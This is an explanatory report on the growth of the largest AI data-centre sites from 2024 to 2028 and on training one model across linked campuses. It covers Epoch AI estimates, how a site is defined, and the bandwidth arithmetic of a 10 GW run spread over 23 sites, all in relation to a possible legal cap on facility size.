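# Whether training across several campuses will slow the growth of the largest single AI site

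## What counts as one AI site, and how one training run can use several

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings whose computers train artificial-intelligence models and run them for users. Specialised chips, such as NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units, do most of the work, and the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of these chips. A developer produces a model in one long, continuous computation called a training run, and measures the run's size by its total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP).

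Developers used to carry out each training run in a single place, but some now split a run across data centres in different locations. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the data centres are not public. They call this "distributed training" because one company directs all the sites, and use "decentralised training" for projects in which a community pools its machines and nobody is in charge. The companies with the largest campuses use distributed training.

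Training one model across several sites matters for a possible legal cap on the size of any one AI facility, because the drafters would probably start from the size of the largest existing site. If several smaller sites can do the work of one very large site, developers may stop building very large ones, and the largest site would then grow more slowly up to 2030. Developers may also build sites as large as the power supply allows and link them. In that case the largest site would keep growing, but its size would still understate the computing power a company can use to train one model.

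### Three quantities that can move separately

The largest site, the largest linked cluster and the largest training run are easy to confuse. A site, or campus, is one or more data-centre buildings at a single location that a company develops as one facility. A linked cluster is two or more sites connected by dedicated fibre so that they can work on one training run. The size of a site or cluster is the amount of equipment it has, while the size of a training run is the amount of work done, which depends on how much of the equipment the developer assigns to it and for how long.

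A hypothetical company has two 500-megawatt (MW) sites full of identical chips. In its first year, it trains a model at one site for 100 days.

| Year | What the company does | Largest site | Largest linked cluster | Largest run (year 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trains at one site | 500 MW | none | 1 |
| 2 | Lays fibre between the two sites | 500 MW | 1,000 MW | 1 |
| 3 | Trains at both sites together for 100 days | 500 MW | 1,000 MW | 2 |
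| 4 | Opens a separate 800 MW site to answer customers' queries | 800 MW | 1,000 MW | 2 |
| 5 | Trains at the linked pair for 200 days | 800 MW | 1,000 MW | 4 |

Each column changes in a year when at least one of the others does not. Anyone who tracks only the largest site could misread year 4, when the company sets a record for site size but its capacity to train does not change.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the largest company-owned AI systems of 2019 to 2025 had about ten times the computing speed that the largest reported training runs needed. They calculated the speed needed by dividing the operations in each run by its duration and assuming that chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed. The comparison leaves out the experiments that precede a final run. The factor of ten is also rough, because the researchers estimate that their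 data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. It still suggests that the owner of the largest system could usually have trained a much bigger model without a bigger site.

### Measuring a site

The boundary of a site is partly a convention. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of large AI data centres, counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or an operator, and house hardware specialised for AI. The buildings need not have a network between them. Pilz and colleagues considered four definitions of a single system and chose the contiguous campus. They rejected a single building as too narrow, since fast networks can join several buildings on one campus, and a fixed radius of 2 or 5 miles as impractical, because they did not know exactly where most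 systems were. They also considered counting any system able to train a large model, regardless of the distance between its parts, but owners almost never publish how their machines connect.

Some cases are still hard to classify. Epoch AI lists Meta's Prometheus as one data centre but also refers to "one of the sites" of Prometheus. Under the 10 km rule of thumb, two campuses with the same owner would count as one site if they were 8 km apart and as two if they were 15 km apart, regardless of any fibre connecting them.

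A site's size is usually measured by its electrical capacity. Epoch AI defines IT power as the power available to the servers, network and storage. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and other overhead. Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying IT power by a ratio called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), normally 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. One of its records for Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that OpenAI uses, lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW in total. Comparing one site's IT power with another's total power can therefore introduce an error of 20 to 40 per cent. Both figures are capacities, and average consumption is lower.

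Computing capacity needs a unit of its own, because chips differ. The H100-equivalent expresses a site's peak speed as the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would match it:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak operations per second per chip}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

A site's H100-equivalents are its peak operations per second divided by the peak speed of one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, the number format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. The Abilene record lists 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 255,000 H100-equivalents. This is a theoretical maximum, so a site with a poor internal network or immature software will train more slowly than its H100-equivalents suggest.

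A site's computing capacity can grow while its power stays the same, because newer chips do more operations per watt. If the owner of a 500 MW site replaces its chips with a generation twice as efficient, the site's computing capacity doubles and its power stays at 500 MW. Pilz and colleagues found that gains in efficiency came almost entirely from new chips, since the overhead of the buildings was already small. The same effect appears when sites are compared. In Epoch AI's 2026 figures, Amazon's New Carlisle campus has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, while Abilene has 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, or over 50 per cent more computing capacity per megawatt. New Carlisle is therefore larger by power and Abilene by computing capacity, though the order by power is uncertain. Epoch AI works largely from satellite images of cooling equipment and expects a given estimate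 of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 per cent of the time. A cap in megawatts would still let a site's owner add computing capacity with every new generation of chips.

### How many chips train one model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps, and every step has the same four parts:

1. The software takes a batch of text from the training data.
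2. The model predicts each next piece of the text, and the software measures how wrong the predictions are.
3. The software works backwards through the model and calculates, for every parameter, how a small change in it would alter the error. The complete set of these values is the gradient.
4. The software shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This is the update, and the next batch starts from the updated model.

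One batch for OpenAI's GPT-3 would hold about 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training. The parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training needs 4 to 10 times that much memory. No single chip has enough memory for that, and even if one did, it would need years to process the data.

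Data parallelism is the simplest way to share the work. Each of several identical copies of the model receives a different part of the batch and calculates a gradient from that part alone. The copies then combine their gradients, an exchange that engineers call gradient synchronization. With $n$ copies and equal parts, the gradient for the whole batch is just the average:

$$g = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n}$$

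Every copy applies the same update from $g$, so the copies stay identical, and apart from rounding, the result is what one very large machine would have produced from the whole batch. Avesani and colleagues give a small example with eight GPUs, each holding a full copy of a 128-million-parameter model. Each GPU processes 65,536 tokens (words or fragments of words), and then all eight take part in one exchange of about 256 megabytes, two bytes for each parameter. The amount of data exchanged grows with the model, but the exchange happens only once per update.

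In synchronous training, no copy of the model begins the next step until the exchange is complete, so the slowest copy limits the speed of the whole run and one broken chip can stop it. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) estimated in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a run of that size would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44 per cent of the time for training. They raised that share to 80 per cent by removing only the damaged copy from the run while the others continued.

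### Which traffic can leave the building

Data parallelism alone works only if each copy of the model fits on one chip. Large models do not fit, so engineers also split each copy across many chips, which produces a very different kind of traffic.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each of the model's layers, which data pass through in order. The chips that share a layer must combine partial results before the calculation can continue, typically twice on the way forward through the layer and twice on the way back, according to Avesani and colleagues. Even a model with only 12 layers needs 48 exchanges for each portion of data, so any delay is repeated 48 times, whereas gradients are exchanged only once per update. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained an earlier family of models, places tensor parallelism at the innermost level for this reason,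 usually within one server. Newer hardware extends this limit to a rack, a cabinet of chips with very fast connections between them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of an NVIDIA rack with 72 GPUs.

Pipeline parallelism gives whole layers to different chips. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so eight chips could take 12 each, with each chip passing its results to the next. Chips communicate only with their neighbours, and less often than in tensor parallelism. Sources differ on how far apart those neighbours can be. *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (2026) ranks pipeline parallelism as the most tolerant of delay and notes that it works across racks. The Llama 3 engineers instead put data parallelism in the outermost position, and Avesani and colleagues advise keeping consecutive stages close together because each stage is idle until its input arrives. *CrossPipe*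 (2025) studies pipeline schedules that run between data centres, so distance doesn't rule out pipeline parallelism, but developers usually keep the pipeline inside one building or site.

That leaves gradient synchronization as the traffic best suited to long distances. In the Meta design, all the chips running one copy of the model are in the same building, and only gradients pass between buildings, where a message takes 30 times as long to arrive as within a rack. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* applies the same division to sites far apart, with tensor and pipeline parallelism within each site and data parallelism between them. Whether the exchange can finish quickly enough over hundreds of kilometres depends on the fibre's capacity and the time between updates.

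This division also sets a low minimum size for a useful site. Each site must hold at least one full copy of the model, which in Meta's case took thousands of GPUs out of about 100,000. Larger models will need more. But if developers keep building sites with hundreds of thousands of chips, the need to keep one copy together explains little of that size, and the main reasons must be cost, reliability, convenience or the other work a site does.

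### Facility caps and the baseline

A facility cap is a legal or treaty limit on the power or computing capacity of one AI facility. Drafters would normally base the limit on an existing quantity, called the baseline. The size of the largest existing site is an obvious candidate, because a cap at that level would stop further growth without forcing any owner to dismantle equipment. A lower cap would immediately make at least one existing site illegal.

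Kryś and colleagues describe training in one large data centre as an attractive lever for governance because such sites are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. Epoch AI says their cooling equipment is visible from space. It also tracks the record for the largest site and notes that more capacity at one site makes it easier to train more capable models.

Linked clusters leave the first two reasons intact but weaken the link between the size of the largest site and capability. Suppose a government capped each facility at the size of the invented company's largest site. A cap set in year 1 or year 3 would be 500 MW, even though the company's largest run doubled in between. Both linked sites would comply unless the law treated them as one facility. A cap set in year 4 would be 800 MW because of a site that does no training. The company could then expand each of its two linked sites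 to 800 MW and use 1,600 MW for a single run.

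## The largest single sites, 2024 to 2028

A cap set at the size of the largest existing site would have been about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and about 1.1 million in July 2026. Both figures come from Epoch AI's June 2026 series of the largest AI data centres by computing capacity at each date.

| Date | Largest site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 80,000 |
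| Sep 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| Feb 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| Jun 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| Oct 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| Dec 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| Feb 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
| Mar 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| Jun 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 820,000 |
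| Jul 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,100,000 |

The last two rows were still forecasts when the series came out, and they proved accurate. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put New Carlisle at 818,000 and Colossus 2 at 1,112,000.

A later estimate contradicts the two Prometheus rows. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, a timeline updated in October 2026, puts the site at 419,000 H100-equivalents from January to May, which is less than New Carlisle already had in December. On these figures, Prometheus never held the record. The correction doesn't change the start or end of the series, but the May row was too high by a factor of 1.8. A government that took its baseline from outside estimates in May 2026 would have used a number that its source later withdrew.

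All the sites in the table are in the United States. Epoch AI focuses on that country and may have missed a large facility elsewhere, but the foreign sites it knows of are far smaller. For example, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### How fast the record has grown

Epoch AI estimated the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the record:

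$$\ln C(t) = a + bt$$

Here $C(t)$ is the record in H100-equivalents and $t$ is time in years, so the record grows by a factor of $e^b$ each year. The fit gives a factor of 3.3, or a doubling every seven months. It uses only records that sites had already set, not forecasts.

There are only about ten data points, so errors in individual estimates matter a good deal. SpaceXAI disclosed the chips at its two sites, but most owners don't disclose theirs. For the other sites, Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. For a record-holding site, it expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true computing capacity and within three months of the true opening date about 80 per cent of the time.

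To see how much such errors could change the result, Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations. Each one randomly altered the capacities and dates, reselected the record holders and refitted the line. In 90% of the simulations, growth was between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, equivalent to doubling every five to ten months. Epoch AI calls this range illustrative and does not treat it as a true confidence interval.

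The simulations also favour overestimates, because they choose the record holders afresh each time, and a site whose capacity happens to come out too high is more likely to become one. Epoch AI explained this problem three months later in its analysis of electrical power, where it kept the list of record holders fixed. The largest of many uncertain estimates is more likely to be too high than too low, so the real series may have the same bias, and the Prometheus rows look like an example of it.

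The later analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power*, found slower growth. The record for IT power rose from 237 MW at Papillion in August 2024 to 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026. The fitted growth rate is 2.3 times a year (90 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 2.7), or a doubling every ten months, but the fit uses only six records, three of them set by New Carlisle. Dividing the annual growth in computing capacity, 3.3 times, by 2.3 suggests that capacity per megawatt at the largest sites rose by about 1.4 times a year. Better chips therefore explain part of the growth in computing capacity, but bigger sites explain more of it.

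At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which provides a rough test of the June fit. The fitted line, extended to that date, gives between 1.4 and 1.5 million. The record was therefore still on trend 27 months after the series began, by which time several companies had already started to link their sites.

### Builders that kept enlarging one place

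Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana was farmland in early 2024, according to neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. Its first seven buildings consumed about 525 MW, and Amazon planned 23 more, for a total of 2.2 gigawatts (GW). These figures probably refer to total power, since Epoch AI puts the IT power of the first phase at 398 MW. Amazon enlarged the campus to 626 MW of IT power in December 2025, 910 MW in March 2026 and 1,037 MW by November. It reserved all the power for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

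SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has split its Memphis capacity between two sites. Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents in under six months and reached about 280,000 in July 2025. After that, the company put its new capacity into a second site, Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power in October 2025, 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June. The end-of-November update put it at 1,246 MW, ahead of New Carlisle again.

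Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming software. It also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1. SpaceXAI, which owns the largest site, has therefore leased much of its Memphis capacity to Anthropic, a competitor that also uses New Carlisle and other Amazon sites.

Meta built Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, from whatever it could get working quickly. The site is one project, but Epoch AI describes a mix of ordinary data-centre buildings, rented space and weatherproof tents that extends the full length of a business park. Epoch AI's timeline lists 27 buildings, 18 of them tents. QTS and Vantage, which lease out data-centre space, supply some of the others, but Meta owns the chips in every building.

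Electricity has held Prometheus back more than construction has. At the end of August 2026, all 12 tents in the northern part of the site looked complete, but none was connected to a working power plant. In the southern part, infrared drone video showed hot roof vents on four of six tents, and the gas turbines beside them were running at about 69 per cent of their rated capacity. Epoch AI estimated from this that 471 MW of IT power was in operation. It expects six of the northern tents to wait until July 2028, when the gas plant that will supply them is due. If that is right, Meta will have had finished buildings idle for almost two years because it could not get enough power to the site. Such a delay gives a company a strong reason to look for capacity at another site and link the two.

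Meta is also building a much larger campus, Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana. A Meta spokesperson said in 2025 that the company aimed to bring 2 GW online there by 2030 and later expand to as much as 5 GW (Economy Middle East, *Meta unveils multi-billion dollar plans for Prometheus AI data center*). Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have 1,632 MW of IT power in 2028. Adding the overhead Epoch usually assumes for large cloud companies brings total power to just under 2 GW, so Hyperion could reach Meta's 2030 target about two years early.

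### Sites under construction

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 followed with 946 MW and Stargate Abilene with 824 MW. The first two were too close for their order to mean much, and the end-of-November update reversed it. The same ranking lists the sites with the largest planned capacity:

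| Site | Owner | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Microsoft owns the largest planned site, Fairwater Wisconsin, and is also one of the companies that link their sites with a dedicated network. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which would put Fairwater Wisconsin at about $86 billion. Microsoft evidently does not see its network as a reason to keep its individual sites small.

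The planned sites imply a growth rate for the record. Epoch AI expects Microsoft to complete Fairwater Wisconsin in May 2028, about a year and a half after the November ranking:

$$\left(\frac{2263}{1037}\right)^{1/1.5} \approx 1.7$$

The record for IT power would therefore grow about 1.7-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold a year since 2024. The rate falls to 1.5-fold if the starting point is instead the 1,246 MW that Epoch AI later gave for Colossus 2.

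For computing capacity, the June 2026 series runs from 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in July 2026 to 3.7 million at Hyperion in January 2028:

$$\left(\frac{3.7}{1.1}\right)^{1/1.5} \approx 2.2$$

The growth rate of 2.2 times a year depends heavily on future chips. Dividing June's computing estimate for Hyperion by September's power estimate gives about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,200 for Colossus 2 in mid-2026. At Colossus 2's ratio, Hyperion would open with about 2 million H100-equivalents, and the growth rate would fall to about 1.5 times a year.

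In June, Epoch AI expected uneven growth, with no site clearly exceeding Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected Google's Goodnight site in Texas to reach 2 million H100-equivalents that October and a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 3.5 million in November. Hyperion would follow with 3.7 million in January 2028, which Epoch AI expected to bring growth back to the trend. That return would be only partial, because the fitted line passes through about 5.3 million at the start of 2028, and 3.7 million is near the bottom of the 90 per cent prediction interval.

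Epoch AI found that the power of expansions due by early 2027 was roughly on trend, but the three record sites due in 2028 had only about half the power the trend predicts. When it fitted two connected lines to the past and planned records, growth after the break was 1.5x per year. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown because it rests on five forecasts. All five would also be consistent with the slower growth rates in its simulations of the historical data.

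### Why the list understates later growth

Another reason not to treat 1.5 or 1.7 as a forecast is that Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) put the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power at between 1 and 3.6 years, so a site that had not been started by then could still reach 1 GW before the end of 2028.

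The list leaves out sites that companies have not started building. This excludes almost nothing for a date six months ahead, because any very large site that will open by then is already visible in satellite images. But for a date two years ahead, it excludes every site that a company will start next year and finish within twelve months. The list is therefore less complete for later dates, and the missing sites are the ones built fastest. As a result, a curve through the listed sites will bend downwards even if the industry does not slow.

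A similar list made at the end of 2024 would probably have left out Colossus 2. Epoch AI's earliest entry for the site is from February 2025, when it had no computing capacity, and 16 months later it was the largest in the world.

The list also changed substantially between June and November 2026. In June it showed no expansion of Colossus 2 after July 2026, no opening date for Stargate New Mexico, and no growth at Fairwater Wisconsin beyond about 890,000 H100-equivalents in February 2027. By November all three were among the five largest planned sites. Epoch AI knew about all three sites in June but did not yet have dates or sizes for their later phases.

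Some of the omissions may not matter. After reviewing the known sites that could become the largest, Epoch AI concluded in June that the largest site's computing capacity was unlikely to grow by more than a factor of 3.3 a year through 2028. It also considers delays more likely than early openings. If companies finish the planned sites on time, those sites are best read as a low estimate for 2028.

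### How earlier forecasts turned out

Companies often do not finish on time. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five sites would pass 1 GW between January and July 2026. Epoch AI notes that this forecast counted total facility power across a whole campus. The November 2026 rankings use IT power. For example, Abilene's 824 MW of IT power is about 1,150 MW of total power, using Epoch AI's ratio of 1.4 for that site.

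The table converts the 2026 figures to total power. Where the right ratio is uncertain, it gives the range from 1.2 to 1.4.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW of total power | Outcome on the 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | 760 to 890 MW at the end of November |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 810 to 950 MW at the end of November |
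| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | By early November 2026 |

Three of the five sites passed 1 GW by November, two to four months late, and the other two had not. The shortfall at Fairwater Atlanta could be a measurement error, since even its lower figure is within a factor of 1.4 of 1 GW. The delay at Prometheus is better established, because drone images show finished buildings without power. On Epoch AI's current schedule, Prometheus will pass 1 GW of total power between January and July 2027, 8 to 14 months late.

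Epoch AI did better on computing capacity. It forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The site had about 1.1 million for most of the second half of the year and passed 1.4 million only in the last days of November. That final rise is uncertain, because the database can count a phase as operational when its expected date arrives. Prometheus, for example, rose to 676 MW in the database on exactly the day that Epoch AI had scheduled in October.

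The sites due in 2027 and 2028 have a mixed record of keeping to schedule. The first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin opened in April 2026, one month later than forecast, but Epoch AI has moved the site's expected completion from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. Hyperion's first phase is still expected in January 2028. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Goodnight's first capacity that month, but in September it gave a date of December, a six-month delay in three months. Since Goodnight was the first site due to exceed Colossus 2, the lull may end later than Epoch AI thought in June.

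Delays of this size don't change the overall trend much. With the record growing 2.3-fold a year, a four-month delay lowers it at any given date by about a quarter. A constant delay doesn't reduce the growth rate, because every site opens later by the same amount. The rate would fall only if delays became longer as sites grew, and five sites are too few to tell whether that is happening.

### Abilene and the boundary of a site

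The record also depends on which buildings count together. In Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has separate entries for OpenAI's Stargate site and a neighbouring expansion that Microsoft will use. Crusoe is the developer of both. Oracle owns the hardware at the Stargate site and Microsoft owns it at the expansion, which is a good reason to keep the entries separate. But under Epoch AI's definition, a shared operator is also enough to make buildings one site, so the entries should be combined if Crusoe counts as the operator of both.

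The June 2026 series lists the Stargate site at about 1.0 million H100-equivalents from November 2026 and the expansion at about 1.5 million from November 2027. Together they would have 2.5 million, a quarter more than Goodnight. On the published schedule, Cedar Rapids would overtake the combined site four days later, so combining them would hardly matter. But if Cedar Rapids and Hyperion both opened six months late, the combined site would be the largest in the world through the winter of 2027–28. A baseline set that winter would be 2.5 million H100-equivalents if the drafters counted two customers of the same developer as one site, or 2.0 million, Goodnight's total, if they counted them separately.

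Epoch AI's approach has the opposite effect at New Albany. Prometheus counts as one site because Meta owns all the chips, although it occupies a whole business park and includes buildings that belong to several companies. Google and Amazon also have AI data centres in the town, and Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Google's is across the street from Meta's. At the end of August 2026, Epoch AI's figures were 471 MW for Prometheus, 453 MW for Google and 213 MW for Amazon. Counting by location alone would have given New Albany 1,137 MW of IT power, more than Colossus 2 or New Carlisle had at that time, though no single company could have trained a model on all of it.

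Other analysts group campuses by region. The industry newsletter Data Center Richness ranks Google's groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus above any individual campus, although some of their capacity serves ordinary cloud customers. Epoch AI lists those campuses separately, and none of them is among its five largest sites.

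## Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run over 23 sites, and NVIDIA's 1,000 km test

Campuses hundreds of kilometres apart can share a training run if they combine their gradients quickly enough to keep their chips busy. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), Epoch AI worked out what that would take for a 10 GW run with about 100 times the computation of the largest run known at the time. Nobody has built such a cluster. The best-documented long-distance test is NVIDIA's, which split about 3,000 chips between two sites 1,000 km apart.

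### A 10 GW cluster with no site above 800 MW

Epoch AI based its design on spare capacity at American gas plants, many of which run only when demand peaks. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland, for example, generates just 2 per cent of what it could in a year. Epoch AI picked 23 plants between Illinois, New Jersey and Georgia, each with 307 to 779 MW to spare and 10,031 MW in total, and imagined a data centre beside each one. These particular plants would probably not be available, but the total suggests that one region has enough spare capacity for a cluster of that size.

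All of these figures are total power. At the design's overhead ratio of 1.35, the largest site would have about 577 MW of IT power, less than Amazon's New Carlisle campus had in December 2025. A company could therefore assemble 10 GW without setting a record for site size, and a facility cap at the late-2026 record would not affect the design. The count of 23 depends on how far apart plants must be to count as separate sites. By the coordinates in Epoch AI's list, two of the New Jersey plants are about 1 km apart, and two in Georgia are even closer. Under the 10 km rule of thumb, each pair would be a single site if one company owned it, and the largest site would then have 895 MW of total power.

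The 23 data centres would hold about 51,000 racks of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, or 3.7 million GPUs. Their combined peak speed would be about 9.3 million H100-equivalents, six times that of Colossus 2 at the end of November 2026. Even the smallest site would have 110,000 GPUs.

To occupy these chips for 100 days, Epoch AI chose a model with 72 trillion parameters and 2,000 trillion tokens of training data. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 4 trillion. Training takes about six operations per active parameter and token, so the run adds up to

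$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{12}) \times (2 \times 10^{15}) \approx 5 \times 10^{28}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The cluster can do this in 100 days if its chips average 30 per cent of their peak speed. For comparison, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth had 2 trillion parameters and trained on over 30 trillion tokens. A real developer would use much of the computing power to generate synthetic data and do reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Both are easier to spread over several sites, so the design is a deliberately hard case.

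### How long one exchange takes

Each site processes a share of every batch proportional to its computing capacity, and the sites then combine their gradients over a ring of fibre 4,800 km long. Each site cuts its gradient into 23 parts and passes them to its neighbours, and every site that receives a part adds its own values to it. Once a part contains all 23 contributions, the sites pass it on until all of them have it. Data travels in both directions at once, so the exchange takes about as long as one trip around the ring, and each link carries roughly one full gradient each way.

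The time for one synchronization is the propagation delay plus the volume of data divided by the bandwidth:

$$t_{\text{sync}} = L\tau + \frac{Pb}{W}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the ring, $\tau$ the time light needs to cover a kilometre of fibre (5 microseconds), $P$ the number of parameters, $b$ the number of bits per parameter and $W$ the bandwidth of a link. Epoch AI assumes 16 bits per parameter and 6 petabits per second (Pbps) in each direction:

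$$t_{\text{sync}} = 4{,}800 \times 5\ \mu\text{s} + \frac{72 \times 10^{12} \times 16}{6 \times 10^{15}} = 24\ \text{ms} + 192\ \text{ms} \approx 220\ \text{ms}$$

The switches add 28 microseconds per site, less than a millisecond in all. Transmitting the data over the links takes most of the time, and more fibre would shorten this step. Only a shorter route or a faster kind of fibre could reduce the 24 ms propagation delay. Six petabits per second is about 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic.

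Whether 220 ms is short enough depends on how often the sites have to exchange gradients. With $D$ tokens of data and a batch of $B$ tokens, the run needs $D/B$ updates. A batch of 1.1 billion tokens gives about 1.8 million updates, so in a run of length $T$ = 100 days each update can take

$$t_{\text{step}} = \frac{TB}{D} = \frac{8.64 \times 10^{6}\ \text{s} \times 1.1 \times 10^{9}}{2 \times 10^{15}} \approx 4.8\ \text{s}$$

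The exchange adds about 4.5 per cent to the training time, which is within Epoch AI's 5 per cent limit. A run that takes 100 days on one campus would take a little under 105 days on the ring.

This estimate assumes that every chip sits idle during the exchange. In practice, chips can start sending gradients before they have finished calculating. The backward calculation begins with the model's last layer, and the gradients for that layer can leave the site while the chips work on earlier layers. This overlap is limited because each site processes its share of the batch in small portions and adds up the results. In *CrossPipe*'s model, the exchange for any part of the network has to wait for the last portion, so it can overlap with calculation only at the end of each step.

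### Smaller batches and slower links

The weakest assumption in the design is the batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so the model needs fewer updates. Above a certain size, called the critical batch size, extra tokens improve the gradient very little, and processing them wastes computing power.

Epoch AI based its figure for the critical batch size on *Power Lines* (2025), which measured how many tokens and steps models needed to reach the same accuracy with different batch sizes. The critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training data, and extending that curve to 2,000 trillion tokens of data gives a batch of 1.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 trained with batches of at most 63 million tokens, about one-seventeenth as many.

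Another published curve gives a lower value. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from earlier measurements, $B^* = 22.91 \times D^{0.47}$, which gives about 0.36 billion tokens for this run. The largest run in that study used 152 billion tokens, so this is an extrapolation of more than 10,000-fold. The two curves have almost the same exponent, but their extrapolations differ by a factor of three.

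The table repeats the calculation for all three batches, at the planned bandwidth and at a tenth of it. The run would take 100 days without any exchange between sites, so each percentage is also the number of extra days.

| Batch (tokens) | Time per update | Added time at 6 Pbps | Added time at 0.6 Pbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 4.8 s | 4.5% | 41% |
| 0.36 billion | 1.5 s | 14% | 126% |
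| 63 million | 0.27 s | 79% | 714% |

The design has almost no slack. At 6 Pbps, the added time exceeds the 5 per cent limit once the batch falls below about 1 billion tokens. With a tenth of the bandwidth, a 100-day run would take 141 days even with the largest batch. With DeepSeek's batch size, no amount of fibre could keep the run within the limit, because the 24 ms propagation delay alone is 9 per cent of each step.

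The middle case, with a batch of 0.36 billion tokens, would need about 22 Pbps per link to get back to 5 per cent. According to Epoch AI, the smallest site's servers have a total of 44 Pbps of external network capacity, so its two links would use all of it and leave none for traffic between the site's own buildings. Epoch AI notes that separate network devices could do the adding instead of the servers, which would halve the load.

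Later research supports the view that batches can grow with the data, but it doesn't settle the figure. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) found that the number of steps needed at a given batch size depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) treats the useful batch size as growing during the run. If it grows with the square root of the tokens processed so far, the best fixed batch is two thirds of the final value. A run that followed the curve exactly would need about a third more updates than one with the best fixed batch, because its early batches are small. The added time would rise from 4.5 to about 6 per cent, so this matters much less than the uncertainty about the batch size itself.

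In simulations, too, bandwidth is the main constraint. *CrossPipe* simulated training Llama 3 405B at two sites and found that bandwidth made a large difference, while delays between 4 and 128 ms made little. At 4 gigabytes per second, data parallelism between the sites was about three times slower than pipeline parallelism, and the gap became negligible only above 1,024 gigabytes per second. Per parameter, Epoch AI's links have about four times the bandwidth of that threshold, and links a tenth as fast would have less than half the threshold. The comparison is rough because the two runs have different step times.

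*CrossPipe* also concludes that pipeline parallelism generally works better between sites, especially for mixture-of-experts models. Every parameter adds to the gradient exchange, even those a given token doesn't use. A dense model with 4 trillion parameters would need as many operations per token as the model in Epoch AI's design, but its gradients would cross a link in 11 ms instead of 192 ms. A developer short of bandwidth might therefore change the model or how it splits the work before abandoning linked sites.

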